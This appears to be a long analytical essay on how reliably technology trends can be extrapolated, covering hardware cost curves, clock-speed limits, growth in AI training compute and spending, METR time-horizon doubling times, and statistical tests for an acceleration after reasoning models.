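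| 10 | 148-fold | 3.6-fold | 2.6 |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 8.8-fold | 4.4 |

A 3.6-fold error means that the technology reaches the forecast cost two or three years earlier or later than predicted. Few methods for forecasting technology a decade ahead are that accurate. Farmer and Lafond mention that experts' forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the US were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

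### Regime changes in the samples

Farmer and Lafond say that their data contain several clear breaks in trend. The cost of DNA sequencing, for instance, began to fall much faster around 2008, when laboratories switched to new machines. The formula doesn't model such breaks, but the measured errors include their effects. Forecasts also got better as m increased from 4 years to 16. If drifts had changed often, adding older data would have made the forecasts worse. Ordinary breaks therefore seem too small or too rare to make extrapolation useless.

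The samples provide much less evidence about a large change in what drives progress. Nagy and colleagues found that production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, so Moore's Law and Wright's Law gave nearly the same forecasts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' errors usually have the same sign and a similar size.

Moore's law and Wright's law would give different forecasts if production suddenly sped up. Suppose the cost of solar panels falls 10% a year while cumulative production doubles every three years. If production then starts doubling every year and a half, Moore's law still predicts a 10% fall each year, whereas Wright's law predicts 19%. After ten years, the first forecast is nearly three times the second. Nagy and colleagues wrote that their database did not contain enough such cases to show which law would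 be right. It therefore can't show whether a trend over time continues after a large change in its inputs, which is the question behind the Lucas critique.

The choice of technologies also makes extrapolation look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear electricity, which got more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would later be dropped. Even among the remaining 53, progress was slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, although data on such long forecasts are limited.

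### One curve through several kinds of hardware

Computing is the hardest case for critics of extrapolation to explain. During the twentieth century, engineers built calculating machines from mechanical parts, then relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and finally integrated circuits. Each change brought different physics, different factories and often different companies. Yet computation per dollar stayed fairly close to one smooth curve, which would be surprising if changes in the underlying process usually broke trends.

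That curve bent upward on a logarithmic chart, because Kurzweil's doubling times shortened from three years to one. The economist William Nordhaus found a major break around the Second World War. Farmer and Lafond suggest that steady exponential growth may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less. A forecaster who extended the growth rate of the 1930s would have badly underestimated the computers of 2000. Still, progress continued when a technology reached its limits.

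Competition explains part of this. Buyers switch to a new technology when it becomes better value than the old one, so the overall curve follows whichever is ahead. When vacuum tubes became too hot, bulky and unreliable for larger machines, the rewards for developing transistors rose. Such incentives make a long stall less likely, although they would not prevent a sudden jump upwards.

Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article offers another explanation for smooth progress. A complex product has thousands of parts, so even a spectacular improvement in one usually improves the whole only a little. Most gains come from many small innovations, which makes total progress smoother than progress in any one part.

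Demand may also keep different components improving at similar rates. In Farmer and Lafond's data, costs fell 39% a year for transistors, 36% for computer memory and 44% for hard disks. Hard disks store data magnetically, so transistor physics can't explain why their cost fell about as fast. But people buy all three as parts of the same machines, and a faster processor is less useful without more storage.

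None of these explanations requires the curve to be a law of its own. They also show how limited the test was, because the hardware changed several times but people always did the research, in growing numbers, for buyers who wanted cheaper computation. The record is good evidence that Moore's Law can survive another change of materials or chip design, but it includes no period in which AI running on the chips did the research.

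### The roadmap as a self-fulfilling forecast

The chip industry's own expectations helped keep the trend in chips steady. From the early 1990s, American chip companies published a shared roadmap setting out which features future chips would need and when. It became international in the late 1990s and looked about 15 years ahead. Its tables showed in red the targets that nobody yet knew how to meet in manufacturing, so that companies and universities could see where to direct their research.

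Suppose a new generation of chips needs equipment and materials from ten suppliers, and production can't start until all ten are ready. If nine plan to be ready in 24 months, the tenth gains little by finishing in 18, and rushing costs money. Finishing in 30 months would delay everyone and might drive customers to a rival. The tenth supplier therefore aims for 24 months too. The same reasoning would have kept the suppliers at 30 months if everyone had expected that, and they used the roadmap to choose the date.

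This is the narrow Lucas mechanism, but here it preserves a trend. In the Phillips curve example, holding on to old expectations left people worse off, but a supplier who expects the industry to keep to its schedule, and invests accordingly, turns out to be right because people acting on the forecast keep it accurate.

Such an arrangement can end in several ways. One supplier may face a problem it can't solve in time at a reasonable price. Customers may stop paying enough for better chips to cover the rising cost of factories. Or companies may find it worthwhile to beat the schedule. Under the 1994 roadmap, chips with 180-nanometre features were due in 2001, but competition led chip makers to bring them to market in 1999. Later editions brought the dates forward.

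Machine researchers could have a similar effect. If they let all ten suppliers finish in 12 months at no extra cost, no single supplier would gain by moving first, but a large chip maker could profit by getting them all to agree on an earlier date. The trend might then hold for a while after the technology allowed faster progress, and change abruptly when expectations changed. Such an agreement would be easier to arrange now than in 2000, because the number of companies making the most advanced chips has fallen from about two dozen to three.

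The international roadmap can't explain the whole record, because the curve began decades before it. Its final edition came out in 2016, and a successor with a broader scope replaced it.

### The clock speeds that stopped rising

Until about 2004, a processor's clock speed, the number of steps it takes per second, looked as predictable as its transistor count. Intel's first Pentium ran at 66 megahertz in 1993, and a Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, which is a doubling every two years. Extending that trend for another 20 years gives about 3,900 gigahertz, more than 600 times the 6.2 gigahertz that Intel's fastest desktop processor of 2024 reached.

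The cause was heat. A transistor uses power roughly in proportion to C · V² · f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it must move per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that shrinking every dimension and the voltage by the same factor would let a chip run faster without getting hotter. The table shows what happens when dimensions shrink by 30%.

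| Multiplied by | Voltage falls 30% | Voltage fixed, faster clock | Voltage fixed, same clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Transistors per unit of area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

The first column describes most of the progress before 2004. That kind of progress ended because transistors never switch off completely. A transistor turns on above a threshold voltage, but a small current leaks through even below it. To keep transistors fast at a lower supply voltage, engineers also have to lower the threshold, and every cut of 0.1 volts increases the leakage about tenfold or more. That ratio depends on temperature and does not improve as transistors shrink. Once chips had hundreds of millions of transistors, leakage became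 a large part of their power use. By then supply voltages had fallen from 5 volts to a little over 1, and they have fallen only slowly since.

Because the voltage was nearly fixed, raising the clock speed at the earlier rate would have doubled the heat per square millimetre with each generation. Intel cancelled its 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in October 2004 and turned to chips with two processors running side by side.

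Transistor counts kept rising because engineers could still make transistors smaller. They held clock speeds almost steady, switched off idle parts of the chip, and spent the extra transistors on more processors and memory. Nvidia's largest graphics chip had 222 million transistors in 2004. In 2024, a single piece of silicon in its leading AI chip had 104 billion, equivalent to a doubling every 27 months. Programs that could divide their work among many processors kept getting faster, but others gained much less.

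In 2003, the records of clock speeds and transistor counts gave little reason to trust one trend more than the other, but the physics gave reason to doubt that clock speeds would keep rising. Dennard and colleagues had pointed out in 1974 that leakage behaviour would not scale with the rest of the transistor, and an Intel executive warned in 2001 that the heat produced by chips was on course to become unmanageable. The industry's shared expectations were not enough to keep clock speeds on trend. The 2001 roadmap still projected about 29 gigahertz for 2016.

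## Training compute and the money, chips and power behind it

Training compute has grown much faster than transistor counts, though its growth has already slowed once. It has grown faster because developers have used better chips, bought more of them and run them for longer, which takes money, electricity and confidence that the resulting model will be worth the cost.

### The trend OpenAI found in 2018

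OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown nearly twelvefold a year. Compute grew more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program. Doubling every two years would have produced 7-fold growth. According to AI Impacts, a research group, OpenAI's chart covered selected systems that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published information to estimate that compute.

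Two months later, Carey (2018) warned that experiments growing this fast would quickly become unaffordable. If the largest run of late 2017 cost $10 million and a dollar bought 35% more computing each year, a run on the trend would have cost $6 billion by late 2020 and more than $450 billion by late 2022.

Nobody spent enough to keep training compute doubling every 3.4 months. By Epoch AI's estimates of compute for individual models, that rate of growth from AlexNet onwards would have produced a model in May 2020 with about 200 times the compute of GPT-3, then the largest language model. By March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, the trend was about 3,000 times too high.

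In 2024, Epoch AI found strong evidence that growth in frontier training compute had slowed around 2018. It estimated that compute grew 4.2-fold a year after the slowdown, compared with 6.9-fold a year from 2010 to mid-2020. These figures exclude AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

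One possible explanation is that developers' experiments were small at first compared with the hardware already available. Once they saw that larger models worked better, they could quickly scale up training by using more of that hardware. Runs above roughly 10²² operations needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation, but something similar happened later with language models. Their training compute grew more than 9-fold a year while they were catching up with the largest models of other kinds, and about 5-fold a year after they caught up in 2020.

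If the explanation is right, forecasters in 2018 had measured growth during a catch-up period and assumed it would continue after the catch-up ended. Extrapolation worked much better after the slowdown. Starting from GPT-3 and assuming growth of 4- to 5-fold a year gives 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ operations for March 2023. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released that month, is 2 × 10²⁵.

### Where fivefold growth comes from

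The 5-fold annual growth in training compute since 2020 can be split in two ways. The first separates growth in spending from growth in the computing each dollar buys. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, the cost of training has been rising 3.5-fold a year, and AI chips' performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the growth comes from spending and a quarter from cheaper computing, the part that resembles Moore's Law. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

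The second way to break down the growth in training compute is by what the money buys. For models released since 2018, Epoch AI estimated that each year the chips got 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. Multiplied together, these factors give growth of about 3.6 times a year, while compute grew 4.2 times a year over the same period. The gap is mainly due to missing data, since many models lack figures for at least one factor. Developers may also have been using their chips slightly more efficiently.

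The current growth rate is less certain than the long record suggests. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 4- to 6-fold a year. There is little data on closed models released after early 2025, and as of mid-2026 the largest training run of known size was still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

### What four more years would take

If training compute grows fivefold a year from late 2026 to late 2030, it will increase 625-fold. If price-performance keeps improving by 49% a year, it will contribute a factor of about 5 over those four years, and spending on the largest run will have to grow about 127-fold, for example from $1 billion to $127 billion.

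The table shows what the physical factors would have to do if training runs stopped getting longer.

| Factor | Yearly growth since 2018 | Four years at that rate | Needed for 625-fold growth with runs of fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Length of the run | 1.53 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 8.2 | 158 |
| All three | 3.6 | 177 | 625 |

Runs probably will stop getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that developers have little reason to train for more than about nine months, because a run that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Suppose a model has to be finished by a certain date, and the methods and chips available at the start improve at a continuous rate g. A run of length L then achieves an effective amount of training proportional to

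L · e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. With algorithms improving 3-fold a year and chips 1.35-fold, g is 1.4 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Run lengths have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach that limit around May 2027, though the range runs from 2025 to 2029.

This limit changes when the research process changes. If AI systems raised algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 10-fold a year, the best length for a training run would drop to under five months. Faster algorithmic progress could therefore push training compute below its trend.

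With run length fixed, the number of chips would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year, twice its historical rate. Combined with faster chips, that would increase the computing power devoted to a single run 5-fold a year. The largest data centers are growing more slowly. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. The current record holder, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, which would be even slower growth.

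Developers can adjust to some extent by spreading a run over several sites or by taking compute away from experiments. If final training runs used only 10% of a company's research compute, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024, giving them all of it would increase their compute tenfold. That would sustain 5-fold annual growth for 17 months, and the training-compute trend would look normal during that time, but the company would have no compute left for testing new ideas.

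### Money, power and chips in 2026

Frontier developers' computing power has been growing faster than the total supply of AI compute. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4-fold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This was possible because OpenAI was using only 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. The rest ran other companies' models, recommendation systems and many other workloads.

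At these rates, the room to increase their share won't last long. If two companies that together hold 20% of all compute quadruple theirs every year while the total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% in five. Soon after that, they can't grow faster than the total.

The total already grows more slowly than training compute. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a gap between chip generations. But the computing power shipped by Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

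The 2.5-fold rate is about what one would expect from the growth in spending and the improvement in chips. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by some 70% a year, and better chips add 49% a year, which together give 2.5-fold growth (1.7 × 1.49). In May 2026, Epoch AI expected total capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year, almost 1% of world output. If the frontier developers had used up their headroom by 2027 and still wanted 4-fold growth, capital spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of world output. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. If spending stopped rising, growth in the total stock would gradually slow towards the 49% a year from better chips.

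Revenue pays for part of the expansion. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and had reportedly neared $45 billion by May. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending. Demand for chips exceeded supply, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% early in the year. Developers that rented chips therefore got less computing per dollar, even though chips were improving.

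The companies building the data centers have begun to need outside money. In June 2026, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. After that, they have to use savings, borrow or sell shares. Investors were still willing to supply capital in November, when Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in what UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes as the largest stock market flotation in history.

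Electricity sets a slower limit. OpenAI's data centers had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company forecasts a "low double-digit" figure for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year over the last two of those years. Three more years at that rate would bring it to about 190 gigawatts in 2030, enough to power about 190 million American homes, more than exist. All the world's AI chips together currently draw tens of gigawatts. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so companies must choose most of the sites they want to use in 2030 by 2028.

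### Spending that depends on belief

Data centers take so long to build that developers have to order them based on what they expect models to earn. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue might consider a contract for $50 billion of computing a year, starting in two years. If it expects revenue to triple each year, it will have $180 billion by then and can easily pay. If it expects revenue to grow by half each year, it will have $45 billion and can't cover the contract. A lower revenue forecast is enough to stop the order, even if the chips, power and models haven't changed.

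In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive said that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" was only a few years away. He and the host then discussed whether Anthropic was investing too little in compute for a company that believed this. Caution is reasonable for a developer that is confident such AI is coming but unsure when, because it has to pay for the compute even if the revenue arrives late.

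This is the narrow Lucas critique applied to compute. Investors' expectations and the compute trend help produce each other. More compute leads to better models. These bring in revenue and raise hopes for the next generation, which attracts money for more compute. Changes in expectations can quickly change the trend's slope. Nvidia's AI sales surged in 2023, rising more than fourfold in a year, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 persuaded companies that language models were worth buying chips for.

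A disappointing generation of models could set off the same process in reverse. Unlike clock speeds, compute could slow because lenders had lost confidence, without reaching a physical limit. Orders and borrowing would fall first. The effect on training compute might take a year or two to appear, since companies would probably finish many of the data centers already under construction.

Sarma and colleagues consider capital investment a useful signal for forecasters because it reflects informed bets by people who stand to lose money. But investors look at the same capability trends as everyone else, so their spending is only partly independent evidence that the trends will continue.

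### Time horizons if compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* how a slowdown in compute would affect METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. When this product grows by 1%, the horizon grows by γ%. Algorithms improve according to the idea production function, with experimental compute as the only research effort. Over time, algorithmic efficiency therefore grows r times as fast as experimental compute.

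If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, their model gives

growth rate of time horizon = γ · (1 + r) · g

Halving compute growth halves time horizon growth, because it slows both training and the search for better algorithms. Horizons grow 0.9 times as fast as compute if γ is 0.45, as they estimate, and r is 0.95, a value taken from other work. OpenAI's compute and time horizon rose at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025, which is close to this ratio.

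To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues looked at the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which has models of different sizes built with nearly the same methods. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute in a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, partly because the Llama developers had used the same training data for every size. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive.

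The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its own compute spending, which the press reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then slows. With this slowdown, models are forecast to reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the earlier trend continues. At 80% reliability, the slowdown delays the same milestone by seven years.

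More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If the doubling time goes from 7 months to 14, a milestone that is four doublings away when the slowdown starts arrives 28 months late, and one that is eight doublings away arrives 56 months late. If the flattening among the largest models is real, the delays are also longer, and a one-week horizon at 50% reliability would come seven years late instead of two.

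The whole result depends on the assumption that compute limits research and that extra researchers, human or artificial, cannot make up for a shortage of compute. Whitfill and colleagues chose this assumption partly because it keeps the mathematics simple, and they say it rules out an explosion driven by software alone. The historical data can't confirm the assumption, because compute, staff and time horizons all grew together.

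They also tried a version that included OpenAI's staff, which had been growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then reduced the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, a small difference that seems to support the main forecast. But this version counts only human staff. With the same parameters, if compute growth fell from 4-fold to 2-fold a year while AI systems raised the growth of research labour from 1.6-fold to 4-fold, the extra labour would make up for almost two-thirds of the lost growth in time horizons.

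Since the study, time horizons have grown faster than its trend line, and compute doesn't seem to be the reason. Globaia reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's models. The forecast is therefore best read as the expected delay if compute remains the bottleneck, and as an upper estimate of the delay if automated research can partly replace compute.

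### A delay on purpose

Companies can also choose to slow their training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a full pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable but argued that developers need to slow down. He announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

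Outsiders can do little to check the dates. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. It also notes that the company's share prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month on 26 October. A false statement there would have carried legal risk, which is some reason to believe the delay was real.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But at 5-fold growth a year, a model that arrives six weeks late with its planned compute falls only about 17% below the trend line, a gap too small to detect in data that leave the growth rate uncertain between 4-fold and 6-fold.

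The effect on capabilities may be smaller still. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that the AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, which the group thought was slightly too low. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the delay, so its researchers could keep improving the methods for the postponed run. The delay also happens only once, so it can set a company's progress back by about six weeks at most, whereas slower growth in compute puts it further behind every year.

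A rule that applies to every new model has a larger effect. Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. According to Lifland, following that rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants legislators to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day rule would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day rule by 126 days. The delays aren't longer because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

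## The change of training methods in 2024 and the tests for a break

Training compute grew at a fairly steady rate after 2020, but in 2024 developers began to use it differently. Until then, they had improved language models mainly through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Developers make reasoning models by adding a large amount of reinforcement learning after pretraining. They give the model problems whose answers a computer can check, let it work through each one at length, and adjust it to make the approaches that led to correct answers more likely.

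Training methods are part of the process behind the capability trends, so that process certainly changed in 2024. The change was a regime change only if it altered the level or slope of the trends. This is hard to establish because only about 15 models set new records for time horizon between 2019 and late 2025, and each measurement has a wide margin of error. With so little precise data, anyone who expects a break in the trend can find a date that seems to fit.

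### METR's shrinking doubling time

In March 2025, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR (2026) redid the estimate in January with 228 tasks instead of 170, and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
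|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

A later start date gives faster growth in both columns, as expected if progress had accelerated. But the measured growth rate also depends partly on the choice of tasks. On the revised set, two versions of GPT-4 had horizons 35% and 57% shorter than before, while GPT-5's was 55% longer, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

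The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023. A single line through the whole record averages the slow and fast years, so a forecaster who checked only this doubling time would have missed the change. The only hint of a bend was that the straight line fitted slightly less well.

Errors in measuring how long humans take seem to affect the doubling time less than the horizons themselves. METR treats the average time of the people who finished a task as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed attempts, small numbers of people and tasks that nobody finished. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. If every horizon is 30% too short, the line on a logarithmic chart is too low,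 but its slope, which determines the doubling time, is still right.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For instance, METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and real growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

METR's newest results, published in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), cover much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially and gives the doubling time on METR's earlier chart as four months.

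### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most careful test for a break. It covers four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure as functions of *t*, the time since the first model in the data.

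| Curve | Formula | Progress it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Constant within each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at the best-fitting date | Constant, with at most one bend |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c · ln t) | Speeds up very gradually |
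| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Speeds up by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Speeds up at a pace set by p |
| Exponential | a + b · e^(ct) | Speeds up by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Reaches infinity at t₀ |

Because the time horizons are already logarithms, a single line here means ordinary exponential growth in the horizon itself.

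A curve with more parameters can usually fit the data more closely, so Epoch AI compared the curves by hindcasting, the method that Nagy and colleagues used on technology costs. For the capabilities index, the first forecasts used only models released up to June 2024, and each later round added one more model. The researchers decided beforehand to focus on the errors in the six months after each cutoff.

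They also prepared the data in four ways, for example by using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases from three developers. A company that releases models more often can make progress look faster than it is, and one of the four methods corrects for that. The main conclusions were the same with all four.

On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up compared with a single line fitted from 2023 onward. Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across those three. Reasoning models started above the line for non-reasoning models and then improved two to three times as fast.

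The jump and the steeper slope cause different forecasting errors. Suppose an index rises by 8 points a year, jumps by 5 when reasoning models arrive, and then rises by 20 a year. A forecast from the old line is 5 points too low right after the jump, 17 after one year and 29 after two. If only the jump had occurred, the forecast would have stayed 5 points too low, and restarting the old line from the latest value would have fixed it.

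Testing predictions protects against curves that follow the past too closely, but not against hindsight in choosing the curves. In 2026, the researchers knew that reasoning models had mattered, so they fitted a separate line to them. Nobody could have done this in June 2024, because there were no reasoning models yet.

Gregory Lewis's *General capability* (2026) raises a different objection, that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size. This is a fair criticism of the "two to three times as fast" figure, but some of the evidence for the jump depends only on how models rank, which a change of units cannot alter. In the scores published by Ho and colleagues, for example, GPT-4.5, a large non-reasoning model from February 2025, ranked below o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024.

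### Why the acceleration can't be pinned down further

On any one measure, several of the accelerating curves did about as well as the reasoning split. Epoch AI tested whether removing a single model, or a tenth of the days in the daily data, would change which curve ranked first. Often more than one curve remained a candidate for first place, so Epoch AI couldn't give a precise growth rate.

In an invented example, time horizons double twice a year for two years and then four times a year for two more. A quadratic curve fitted to the five yearly values stays within about a third of a doubling of each, which is well within METR's margin of error. But two years after the last value, the quadratic forecast is 9 times as high as a forecast that continues at four doublings a year, and after four years it is almost 900 times as high.

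The cause of the faster trend is also uncertain. Within the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, trained models to write out their reasoning and let them use more computation per answer. Epoch AI's division into reasoning and non-reasoning models doesn't separate the effects of these changes. How long the faster trend will last depends on which change caused it, because some can continue for longer than others.

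WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted its scores best. Models taking this benchmark get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, which is not how developers have been training them. This mismatch would explain the result, but so would a shortage of data, since the record includes only about a year of models from before the change.

The three measures that accelerated mostly test mathematics and programming. These subjects suit reinforcement learning especially well because a computer can check whether a calculation gives the right number or a program passes its tests. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. The measures also overlap, because the capabilities index and the mathematics index both use scores from FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems.

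METR's November update includes some of that work. Newsroom America describes one task in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models' judgment lags behind their coding, though one round of tests can't establish how fast their judgment is improving.

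### Noticing a break while it happens

Ho and colleagues extended their index to October 2028. The best models had been gaining 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. By their conversion formula, that rate doubles time horizons about every four months. Three more years of such gains would bring the index to about 4.4. They called the forecast naive because it leaves out what drives the trend. Slower growth in compute could make the forecast too high, and AI systems that contribute to research could make it too low.

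The rate of 0.55 units a year is an average over a slower period and a faster one. When Ho and colleagues fitted a single change of slope to the data, the best-fitting date was April 2024, with a rate of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. Extending the faster rate gives about 4.8 by October 2028 instead of 4.4. Under the same conversion formula, time horizons would be more than four times as long at 4.8 as at 4.4.

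They also tested how quickly forecasters could detect a break. They simulated models and benchmarks, doubled the rate of progress at a chosen date, and looked for the change using only the resulting scores. An acceleration counted as detected if the slope after the best-fitting bend was at least twice the slope before it. With a moderate amount of noise, detection took two to three months when all models accelerated.

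The rule also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has just sped up, an alarm raises that chance to only 40%, even if the rule detects every real acceleration. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

The slope of the real data increased 1.95-fold, just under the threshold of 2 for a break. The change dates to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, which makes it harder to attribute all of it to reasoning models. Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, scored only 0.07 above GPT-4, which was a year older. By October, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without reasoning training scored 0.30 above Claude 3 Opus. Some of the increase in slope therefore seems to reflect a slow year followed by a quick recovery.

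### Whether the boost was temporary

A faster trend can end if its cause runs out. When developers began to scale up reinforcement learning, it used a small share of their compute, so they could increase it quickly without spending much more. If pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1, ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110. Another tenfold increase brings the total to 200, and a third brings it to 1,100. By then, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole compute budget, which is limited by money, chips and power.

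The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the main source of recent gains was inference scaling, letting a model compute for longer on each problem when people use it. Developers pay for training once, but somebody pays for this extra computation every time. If each further gain takes several times as much computation, the computation eventually costs more than the answer is worth. Both explanations imply that progress will slow towards its rate before 2024.

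Even then, the boost would have a lasting effect. If time horizons doubled every three and a half months instead of every seven for two years, they would end up 11 times as long as on the old trend. If growth then returned to a seven-month doubling time, every later milestone would arrive two years early.

Ge and colleagues gave this idea a mathematical form in February 2026. Besides fitting one S-curve to METR's data, they tried a model with two:

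time horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Here *base* stands for what a model can do without reasoning training, and *reasoning* stands for what that training adds. Each follows its own S-curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their weights. Because the two are multiplied, reasoning can keep the total rising while the base levels off. In this fit, the base curve began to flatten in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was projected to flatten from June 2026. After that, only another breakthrough of similar size could sustain growth.

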